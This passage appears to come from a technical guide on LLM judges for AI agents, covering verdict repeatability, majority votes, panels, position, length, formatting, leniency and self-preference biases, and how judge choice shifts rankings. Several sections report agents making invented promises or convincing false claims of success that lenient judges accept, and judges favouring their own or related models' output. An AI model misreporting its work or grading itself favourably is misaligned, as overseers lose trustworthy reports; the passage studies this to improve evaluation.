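
Software updates can have a larger effect. When Mohammadi moved the support-desk judges to newer software, still at temperature 0, the judge that saw only the reply repeated its decision on 289 of 400 runs, while the judge that checked each step repeated its decision on 392.

Temperature 0 makes verdicts more repeatable, but not more likely to be correct. Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge wrongly fails a good refund on 60% of calls. At temperature 0, it may well fail that refund every time. The evaluator would also no longer see the calls disagree, which would have shown that the run was borderline. Messing (2026) likewise warns in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that temperature 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

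### How often repeated verdicts differ

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports the largest measurement of this variation on agent runs. Two agents produced 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench, and GPT-4.1 mini judged each conversation twice at a temperature of 0.4. The two verdicts matched on 98.2% of conversations, ranging from 96.5% to 99.4% depending on the agent and task type.

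That figure overstates the judge's consistency, because the judge passed about 95% of the conversations. Two sets of verdicts with that pass rate would match about 90% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.8. The judge's verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Its repeated verdicts on the same conversation differ too rarely for random variation to explain that much disagreement.

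*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, measured how much the judge's random variation affects the final score. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assessed the same saved trajectories three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. With 258 tasks and success rates near 42%, the standard error from all three sources together should be about 3.1 points, so the judge accounts for a tenth of the total variance or less. When the agents were rerun as well, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70. Kimi's 0.70 should include the judge's variation, yet it is lower than the 0.79 for the judge alone, so estimates from three repetitions are imprecise.

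Stability also depends on what the judge assesses. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) had judges score agent trajectories repeatedly on several criteria and measured the consistency of the scores with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure that also works for numerical scores and more than two ratings. Alpha was 0.934 for the agent's efficiency and 0.907 for its choice of tools, but lower for the quality of its plan and its logical consistency, which leave more room for interpretation.

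Ayyagari's main study covers chatbot answers, not agent runs, but it has more repetitions. Four judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, ten times each at temperature 0. The table shows how often two calls on the same comparison disagreed:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
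| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The disagreements were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of comparisons, and two calls on the same one of these disagreed about 40% of the time. Most of this variation averaged out over the 500 prompts, and the models Gemini ranked in the top one, three and five stayed the same in all ten repetitions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of the pairs of repetitions.

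More judge calls would still have done little to settle the close rankings. With Gemini as the judge, 6 of the 9 neighbouring pairs on the Arena-Hard leaderboard were too close to separate statistically. When Ayyagari removed the judge's variation from the calculation, the number stayed at 6, because the benchmark had too few prompts.

Other recent tests at temperature 0 found large differences between judges. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models rescore 15 pieces of exam work with three seeds. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested the consistency of 16 judges with built-in reasoning suppressed. Average test-retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, which has harder questions. The most consistent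 judge, Qwen 3 8B, also had the strongest bias towards answers based on their position in the prompt.

In studies of earlier models, temperature strongly affected how often judges repeated their verdicts. Norman and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. These figures are a poor guide to current judges, especially reasoning models that don't accept a temperature setting.

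For judges that give numerical scores, *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) reports both the average standard deviation of repeated scores for the same run and how often those scores fall on the same side of the pass threshold. It helps to report both because a judge that alternates between 0.69 and 0.71 has a tiny standard deviation but keeps changing its verdict if the threshold is 0.7.

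### Repeated calls and majority votes

An evaluator who calls the judge several times can average the verdicts or take a majority vote. Averaging keeps the expected score the same and reduces the judge term in the formula. A majority vote pushes each run towards the verdict that the judge gives more often. If the calls are independent and each is correct with probability $q$, a vote of three is correct with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$:

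| One call correct | Majority of 3 correct | Majority of 5 correct |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |

Majority voting helps on runs that the judge usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. All the calls use the same model, prompt and evidence, so they share any misunderstanding these cause. If the judge accepts an invented promise on nine calls out of ten, a majority vote of three calls accepts it 97% of the time. In Mohammadi's study, voting brought no measurable gain. The vote missed 42 invented promises, and all three calls had missed 32 of them.

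*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how many times a judge must be called to get a stable majority verdict. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. A single call matched the majority of the 50 in 86.6% of cases. A majority vote needed about 3 calls to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable questions, it needed 15 calls to reach 90%, and 50 calls weren't enough for 95%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority, which may be wrong. The order of the answers also varied between calls, so some of the instability may come from a preference for one position.

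Verdicts are much less stable on some runs than on others, so giving every run the same number of calls is wasteful. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes making more calls for the items whose scores vary most. The shop could judge every refund twice and make further calls only where the two verdicts disagree. This would miss some unstable runs, since two calls can agree by chance.

An even number of calls also needs a rule for ties. Im counted a tie as a pass, so a conversation failed only if both calls failed it. Ties were rare enough that counting them as failures, or using only one call, changed the judge's agreement with human labels by at most 1.8 percentage points. The rule would matter more with a less stable judge. An odd number of calls prevents ties when the only verdicts are PASS and FAIL.

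### Panels of different models

A panel of different judge models can correct errors that repeated calls to one model can't, provided the models make different mistakes. In Inspect, the evaluator lists several models, and each grades the run independently. A grade wins only if more than half of the panel returns it. A model whose reply contains no readable grade casts no vote, but it still counts towards the size of the panel. For a panel of three with partial credit available, the results are:

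| Replies | Result |
|---|---|
| C, C, I | C |
| C, C, no grade | C |
| C, I, no grade | unscored |
| C, no grade, no grade | unscored |
| C, P, I | unscored |

Inspect used to choose the most common grade, and evaluators can still select that rule with the "mode" setting. The majority rule is safer because one surviving vote can't decide the score. But the unscored runs are often the ones on which the panel disagreed, so excluding them carries the same risk as excluding unreadable verdicts. Inspect stores the individual votes, so evaluators can check for this.

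Messing compared panels with repetition on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbot replies are safe, and included the choice of judge as a source of uncertainty. Compared with one judge and one prompt, using three judges and three prompt wordings cut the standard error by 49% with nine times as many judge calls. Using three judges, five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls. Differences between judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the mean, and repetition noise less than 0.5%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the related point that adding judges reduces the variance that comes from judges favouring different systems, while adding items doesn't.

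Zhu and colleagues propose rotating a panel's judges, so that each run gets one judge and each judge assesses an equal share of the runs. Differences in average strictness then cancel out. To test this, they ranked five chatbots on MT-Bench with five judge calls per question and compared the winner with the full panel's winner. The winner differed in 51% of simulated evaluations with a single judge, in 27% when all five judges assessed one answer, and in 20% when each of the five assessed a different answer to the question.

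However, the rotation in that test needed five answers per question, and the budget counted only judge calls. Agent runs can cost far more than the judging, so for agents it's cheaper to rotate the judges across tasks and run each task once. The comparison also treats the panel's average as the correct score, so avoiding errors that all five judges share doesn't improve the measured accuracy.

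## Systematic bias in judge models

Judge bias is error that leans in one direction, so repeating the verdicts doesn't remove it. With a bias of $b$, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the mean score is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\bar{s})}.$$

Suppose the refund judge's 6-point gap from the human labels is all bias. With 100 runs and one judge call each, that bias raises the typical error from 4.7 points to 7.6. Unlimited judge calls on the same runs would lower the error only to 7.3 points, and 500 tasks with one call each would lower it to 6.4, because adding calls or tasks can't bring the error below the 6 points of bias.

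Many biases also change the order of the agents, because they depend on how an agent writes or which company trained it.

### Position

In pairwise judging, a judge may favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. Swapping the answers changes the text the model processes, so the verdict may change too. To measure the effect, evaluators show the judge each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge then picks the answer shown first half the time, so the position bias is $|P(\text{first}) - 0.5|$, where $P(\text{first})$ is the fraction of verdicts that favour the answer shown first.

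Norman and colleagues studied 21 judge models from nine providers. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench with expert preferences, 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 from RewardBench. In separate parts of the study, they compared verdicts with the labels, repeated each judgment three to five times, and tested for position and length bias. They collected about 541,000 judgments over five weeks in March and April 2026.

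Position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, a bias of 0.192 would mean that one position won about 69% of the time. Newer and larger models tended to show less bias, but not always. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125, far more than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A judge can be consistent and still biased, since one that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. The two judges with the strongest position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had test-retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988.

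Answer order can affect a judge's verdicts even when its position bias is near zero. If the judge switches towards the first answer on some pairs and towards the second on equally many others, the switches cancel. The flip rate counts switches in both directions, because it is the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 in the 21-judge study, but *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that its flip rate was 14.7% on LLMBar, a benchmark whose wrong answers are designed to look attractive. Order can also matter more on harder questions. Llama 3.3 70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench.

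The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Soumik (2026) tested this with five judges in *Judging the Judges*. Agreement with human labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench but fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar. The labels probably explain the difference. MT-Bench's human labels include some ties, but every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie there is always an error. Swapping removes the advantage of a position but doesn't show which of two conflicting verdicts is right.

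A pointwise judge sees only one trajectory, but it can still have position bias because its rubric lists the score levels in some order. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight judges rubrics with five score levels and rearranged the levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the level listed last 31.4% of the time and the one listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while GPT-OSS 120B was close to even.

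Just reordering the levels in the rubric changed which candidate ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. The bias also appeared in rubrics with only two levels, so PASS/FAIL verdicts may be affected too. None of the four datasets contained agent runs, but a scorer for agents uses the same kind of list of levels.

Averaging over several random orders reduces the problem. For the strongly biased judges, it also improved the correlation with human scores by up to 0.083. Three orders gave about two thirds of that gain, and five gave 85%. The shop's evaluator could list PASS first in half the calls and FAIL first in the other half, or at least check on a sample whether the order matters.

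### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing useful. Preferring a longer answer isn't necessarily bias, because the extra text may be useful.

Two studies that used the same judge models came to very different conclusions about it. Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench, and found values of about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges. Soumik built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but without new facts. An unbiased judge should call these ties. The bias score is

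$$b = P(\text{prefers the longer}) - P(\text{prefers the shorter}),$$

so 1 means that the judge always prefers the longer answer and −1 that it always prefers the shorter one. All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger study. The last column gives Soumik's equivalent score for formatting.

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer answers (Soumik) | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) |
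|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The measures capture different things. MT-Bench pairs differ in accuracy, completeness and much else, and these differences can outweigh or hide a preference for length. The correlation can also be near zero if a judge favours long answers to some questions and short answers to others. Soumik's pairs hold the facts constant, so even a slight preference can decide the verdict. This makes the test sensitive, but its score measures how often length breaks a tie, not how large a difference in quality length can outweigh.

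With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02, so the values in the table are indistinguishable from zero and from each other. It would also help to know how length correlates with the human verdicts, because if people preferred the longer MT-Bench answers for being better, an accurate judge should show a positive correlation too. In Soumik's results, Claude's preference for brevity is a net six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance. The positive scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are harder to attribute to chance.

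Soumik also cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the full version 88% to 100% of the time, so they could detect a loss of content. None of the debiasing methods reduced the length preference across all the models.

Neither study tested pointwise scoring. A judge might still mistake a long refund reply for a thorough one, especially under a rubric for general helpfulness. The shop could test this by padding some good and some bad replies with filler and comparing the pass rates before and after.

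### Formatting

Formatting had a larger effect than length on four of Soumik's five judges. Each test pair gave the same content in plain prose and in Markdown. The scores average over both orders of the two answers, so a preference for the first answer can't explain them.

Judges may prefer Markdown because it makes an answer easier to read. To test this, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. The annotators preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while the judges other than GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Two annotators is a small sample, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

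Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soumik also recommends converting all answers to the same format before judging. This removes the visible difference, but it would be a mistake when formatting is part of the task, such as when a customer asks for a table.

As with length, the pairwise test magnifies small formatting preferences. In pointwise scoring, formatting probably matters most for borderline runs and broad criteria. It has less influence when the rubric asks whether the reply gives £40 and five working days than when it asks whether the reply is clear and professional.

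### Leniency and severity

A lenient judge passes too many failed runs, and a severe one fails too many good runs. This bias applies directly to pointwise agent scoring. Its effect on the score depends on how often the agent really succeeds. If the true success rate is $\pi$, and the judge has a true-positive rate $t$ and a false-positive rate $f$, the bias in the score is

$$b = (1-\pi)f - \pi(1-t).$$

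The refund judge had $t = 0.90$ and $f = 0.30$. It scores an agent with a 60% success rate at 66% and one with a 90% success rate at 84%. The real gap of 30 points shrinks to 18, although the judge applies the same standard to both agents.

Judges of agents are often too lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operated websites, computers and phones. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. Failures made up 57% of the runs, so the judges had somewhat more chances to accept a run wrongly than to reject one wrongly. But Sun and colleagues also found that the judges relied too much on the agent's own account, as did the judges of web agents described earlier. On 284 especially difficult runs, the judges'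 average accuracy was 52%, and none reached 70%.

Not all judges are lenient, however, and two judges with similar accuracy can err in opposite directions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% across 60 judge designs. But on items the study calls near-agreement, some judges made only false-positive errors and others made only false-negative ones. The leniency rate on those items was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

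Narrower criteria can change this balance. In the same study, replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one lowered the leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%. Accuracy changed little, so the extra detail mostly made the judges stricter. This helps when a judge is lenient but may hurt when it is already strict. More reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency.

### Self-preference and the control it needs

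Self-preference is a judge's leniency towards its own output or that of related models. In tests on news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models favoured their own summaries, and that this preference was correlated with the ability to recognise them.

A common explanation for self-preference is that a judge may favor text to which it assigns high probability, and a model assigns higher probability to its own text than to most other text. The evidence for this is mixed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and length than to the probability of the text.

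A judge model that often chooses its own answers isn't necessarily biased toward them. If its answers really are better in 80% of comparisons, a perfect judge should choose them 80% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at cases where the judge's own answer is worse. But a model that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, so choosing its own answer may be a mistake rather than bias.

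Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions where the judge's own answer lost to a reference answer, and measured how strongly the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a losing answer from another model and measured the vote again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

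With this control, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured without it remained across 37,448 comparisons. The effect disappeared in a repeat of the 2024 summary tests, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. But on a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B was still 23 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. The judges in these tests are old, but tests of newer judges also need a control.

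### Twenty models and equal-quality answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, took another approach and compared answers of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and Yang and colleagues treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each model then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure of self-preference is

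$$\beta = \rho - \rho_{\text{null}},$$

where $\rho$ is how often the model chose its own answer in both orders, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is how often it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference, at 0.307 (0.741 − 0.434). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, meaning it tended to choose other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured themselves, nine significantly favoured others, and three showed no significant bias. Better models weren't reliably fairer. Tech Times' report on the study, *When AI Grades AI* (2026), emphasises that capability can come with more self-preference, but the nine models that favoured others matter just as much for choosing a judge.

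The equal-quality condition is weaker than it sounds, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline also doesn't remove preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. It counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so a preference for lists, for example, cancels out in the baseline. If a model favors lists and also writes them, the effect remains in $\rho$ and looks like self-preference.

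### Self-preference when judging one run at a time

Pombal and colleagues tested the pointwise case with criteria that code can check, such as whether a reply contains no commas or a program passes a particular test. For each judge, they divided its false-positive rate on its own output by its average false-positive rate on the output of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and general leniency alone doesn't produce a high ratio.

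On the instruction-following tests, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these were statistically significant. The programming tests gave much larger ratios, including 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's overall accuracy there was 97%, so its ratio compares rates that are mostly small. The ratio may also reflect faults that GPT-5 can't detect, since it might not have written them if it could. Pombal and colleagues still found high ratios among tests of similar difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the average judge's performance, which doesn't rule out faults that only GPT-5 misses. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 is a poor choice for judging its own code.

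On medical conversations with subjective criteria, GPT-5 rated itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel did, after adjustment for its general strictness. But the two Llama 4 judges marked their own failed outputs as passing less often than they did those of unrelated models.

A judge's general strictness or leniency can easily distort such comparisons. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety in chatbots, Gemini scored its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did, but it also scored all replies about 0.70 points higher, so only about 0.3 points are specific to its own. Claude scored its own replies 0.12 points lower than the others did, but it scored replies in general about 0.64 points lower, so its own replies got about half a point more than its usual strictness would predict. That half point may not be self-preference either. If Claude's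 replies were mostly good, all three judges may have scored them near the top of the scale, which would narrow the gap between Claude and the others.

### Phone agents and their own family's judges

For agent runs, the most direct test comes from *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Two of its judge models, GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL 72B, had also powered phone agents in the study. The test compares false-positive rates on failed runs:

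$$D = (f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{other}}) - (\bar{f}_{\text{own}} - \bar{f}_{\text{other}})$$

The first bracket is the judge's false-positive rate on its own family's agent minus its rate on the other agents. The second is the same difference averaged over the four other judge models, which measures how hard that agent's failures are to detect.

| Judge | Own family's failures passed | Other failures passed | D, in points (95% interval) |
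|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 13.4% | 31.7% | −8.8 (−11.6 to −5.8) |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.3% | 8.7% | +2.1 (−3.4 to +7.8) |

GPT-5 mini passed its own agent's failed runs almost three times as often as other agents' failed runs, but the other judges also passed that agent's failures more often, by 12.5 points. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from that agent's failures being harder to spot. Qwen was harsher towards its own family. With the simplest of the six judging methods, GPT-5 mini did show 11 points of excess leniency towards its own agent, but this result is based on 56 failed runs and its interval has a lower bound of 0.8 points.

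The test found no systematic leniency, but two judges are too few to rule it out for all agents. A phone agent's trajectory is mostly taps and screenshots, which may carry less of a model's style than a written reply. The kettle agent's message to the customer is more like the text in the other studies.

### Hidden names, narrower questions and unrelated judges

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop judges from favouring their own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, even when the names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%, and removing the rubric made no difference.

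Asking narrower questions reduced self-preference in pairwise judging. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat and much less for the other three. Asking for reasoning before the verdict didn't reliably help. Narrow questions don't eliminate self-preference, since Pombal and colleagues found it even with single, objective criteria.

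Choosing a judge from a different model family than the agent's prevents the judge from favouring its own output and avoids blind spots that related models would share. But judges also differ in leniency. In the psychological-safety study, replacing GPT-5 with Gemini would have raised the average score by half a point. When the agents come from several families, there may be no judge unrelated to all of them. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

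A judge and an agent from different companies also aren't necessarily independent. Dawei Li and colleagues showed in 2025 that a judge can favour models trained on text that the judge generated, which they call preference leakage. According to Tech Times, the training text can also come from a model that the judge was derived from, a model derived from the judge, or another model in the judge's family. An agent may therefore have learned the style of another company's judge, and few developers disclose enough about their training data for an evaluator to rule this out. An evaluator with some human-labelled failures can still use the test from the phone-agent study to check whether the judge passes more of that agent's failures than other judges do, after allowing for the judge's leniency towards other agents.

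## How scores and rankings change with the judge model

Suppose the shop has saved 100 refund runs from each of three support agents, and two judge models assess them with the same prompt, rubric and settings. Apart from random variation in the verdicts, any difference between the two sets of scores comes from the judge model. Changing the judge can move all the scores up or down, change the gaps between the agents, or change their order. A shift in all the scores can change which agents pass if the shop requires a score above 0.7 before release, but the shop can ignore it if it only wants the best of the three and the order stays the same.

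### Shifts, gaps and order

Adding the leniency bias from the previous section to an agent's true success rate $\pi$ gives its expected score,

$$s = f + (t-f)\,\pi,$$

where $t$ and $f$ are again the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If these are the same for every agent, the expected gap between two agents is their real gap multiplied by $t - f$. The order is then correct as long as the judge passes successful runs more often than failed ones. Here are three invented judges:

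| Agent | True success rate | Judge A: t = 0.90, f = 0.30 | Judge B: t = 0.80, f = 0.20 | Judge C: t = 0.95, f = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 80% | 78% | 68% | 77% |
| Second | 60% | 66% | 56% | 59% |
| Third | 55% | 63% | 53% | 54.5% |

Replacing judge A with judge B lowers every score by 10 points and doesn't change the gaps between agents. Replacing it with judge C widens the gap between the first and third agents from 15 points to 22.5. Neither replacement changes the ranking, because that requires a judge's error rates to differ between agents. For example, if the third agent makes convincing claims of success when it has failed, judge A might pass 40% of its failures instead of 30%. This would raise the agent's score to 67.5%, ahead of the second agent.

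In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, the alternative judges were more lenient than the main judge by a roughly constant amount, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

Changing the judge model can change scores substantially. *MirrorBench* (2026) tests how human-like simulated users are. With the same simulated user and assistant, one of its scores ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge. GPT-4o, which had also played the user, gave the highest score, so self-preference may have contributed.

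*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, found that judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits (units of log-odds), about a third of the range of ability among the models it tested. A difference of 1.10 logits raises a 50% chance of passing to 75% but a 90% chance only to 96%, so switching judges changes a very good agent's score less than an average one's.

Stronger models may be stricter judges. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), 12 models judged one another, and those that ranked higher tended to give lower scores (r = −0.685). Upgrading the judge may therefore lower an unchanged agent's score. The correlation doesn't show that the stricter judges were more accurate.

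*SkillForgeBench* (2026) shows a shift and a change in the gaps together. Two judge models assessed three agents on the same 50 tasks, and these are the completion scores for agents working without written skill instructions:

| Agent | GPT-5.5 as judge | Sonnet 5.5 as judge | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.8 | 78.4 | 67.9 | −10.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.1 | 65.8 | −7.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.5 | 60.7 | −10.8 |

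The agents' order was the same here and on the benchmark's five other scores. But Opus's lead over GLM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.1, while GLM's lead over Gemini grew from 1.6 to 5.1. If the change of judge had affected all three agents' scores alike, both gaps would have changed by the same factor. Either one of the judges gave GLM relatively more lenient scores, or chance produced the difference, which is plausible with 50 tasks.

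### Thirty judges of phone agents

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* has human labels, so unlike these comparisons, it shows which judge was closer to the truth. Its dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks from six existing benchmarks, covering 59 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four per run. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

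The researchers combined six judging methods with five judge models, which makes 30 judges. They adapted five of the methods from earlier benchmarks and designed a simple baseline themselves. The table shows each judge's accuracy, in per cent:

| Method and main evidence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GLM-4.6V | GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5-VL 72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AndroidArena: text record of actions and screen elements | 79.0 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 88.2 | 84.6 |
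| A3, final state: last screenshot and its elements | 78.4 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.5 |
| A3, essential states: separate check of each subgoal | 81.3 | 83.7 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 80.0 |
| SPA-Bench: all screenshots, with taps marked | 84.7 | 89.8 | 82.2 | 90.6 | 80.1 |
| AgentRewardBench: last screenshot, elements and step summary | 87.2 | 89.3 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| Simple baseline: actions and up to 48 screenshots | 86.0 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 85.7 |

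The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best and worst judge models differed by 5.6 to 10.5 points when the method was fixed, and the best and worst methods differed by 5.7 to 14.4 points when the judge model was fixed. GPT-5 mini was the least accurate of the 30 judges with one method and the second most accurate with another, so calling a model a good judge makes little sense without naming the method.

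The researchers also split the variance of the 30 accuracy figures into a part due to the method, a part due to the judge model, and a remainder for particular combinations of the two:

| Methods included | Method | Judge model | Remainder |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All six | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Without the two A3 methods | 11% | 49% | 40% |

The two A3 methods were the weakest overall, and they account for most of the method's share in the first row. An evaluator who might pick a weak method should therefore focus on the method first, while one who already has a good method will probably gain more from a better judge model. The second row is less trustworthy than the first because the researchers chose which methods to leave out after seeing the results, and they present it only as a sensitivity check.

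### Phone-agent rankings

According to the study, the choice among these judges shifted agent rankings by up to 13 positions. The judges differ in method as well as model, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the model alone. The shift is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the ranking is crowded. It has 24 entries, one for each of the four agents on each of the six benchmarks, and human labels put the success rates of seven entries between 49% and 54%. Each entry is based on only 19 to 67 runs, so a single run can change the order. For example, UI-TARS succeeded on 10 of its 20 AndroidLab runs, and one more success would lift it past the four entries directly above it.

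Looking at one method isolates the judge model. These are the results for the SPA-Bench method, with the false-positive rates and the share of runs passed calculated from the published accuracy figures:

| Judge model | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Runs passed | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 98% | 40% | 71% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 15% | 57% | 0.97 |
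| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 14% | 55% | 0.96 |
| GLM-4.6V | 85% | 21% | 55% | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 8% | 45% | 0.92 |
| Human labels | | | 53% | |

Changing only the judge model moved the overall pass rate from 45% to 71%, but every judge ranked the 24 entries much as people did. The success rates Qwen gave were off by 17 points on average and Claude's by 8, yet the two judges had the same rank correlation. One judge passed 40% of the failed runs, and the correlations do not show this.

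The order is sometimes less stable than this. With AndroidArena's text-based method, the rank correlation was 0.95 with GPT-5 mini as the judge but 0.69 with Claude, which missed a third of the successful runs.

Across all 30 judges, the more accurate ones also tended to rank the entries better (correlation 0.89). Precision, the share of a judge's passes that are correct, did not correlate with ranking quality (0.00). A judge can be right about nearly every run it passes and still rank agents badly if it misses more of one agent's successes than another's. The judges differ in method as well as in model.

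### Opposite errors, and votes among methods

To find errors that don't depend on one method, the researchers looked for runs that a judge model got wrong with at least four of the five adapted methods. GPT-5 mini misjudged 48 runs this way, marking 30 successful runs as failures and 18 failed runs as successes. Qwen misjudged 78, and 71 of those were failed runs it marked as successes. Only 22 runs were on both lists. Both models used the same methods, so this difference comes from the judge model.

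GPT-5 mini's most common mistake was to rely too much on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then went to another screen, and the judges concluded that the folder didn't exist. Qwen tended to overlook conditions in the task or accept partial results. When the task was to find the nearest car park, it accepted any car park.

A judge's leniency depends on the method as well as the model. GPT-5 mini is strict mainly with methods that show it little of the run, such as those that include only the final screenshot. With the SPA-Bench method, it wrongly passed about 65 runs and wrongly failed about 22.

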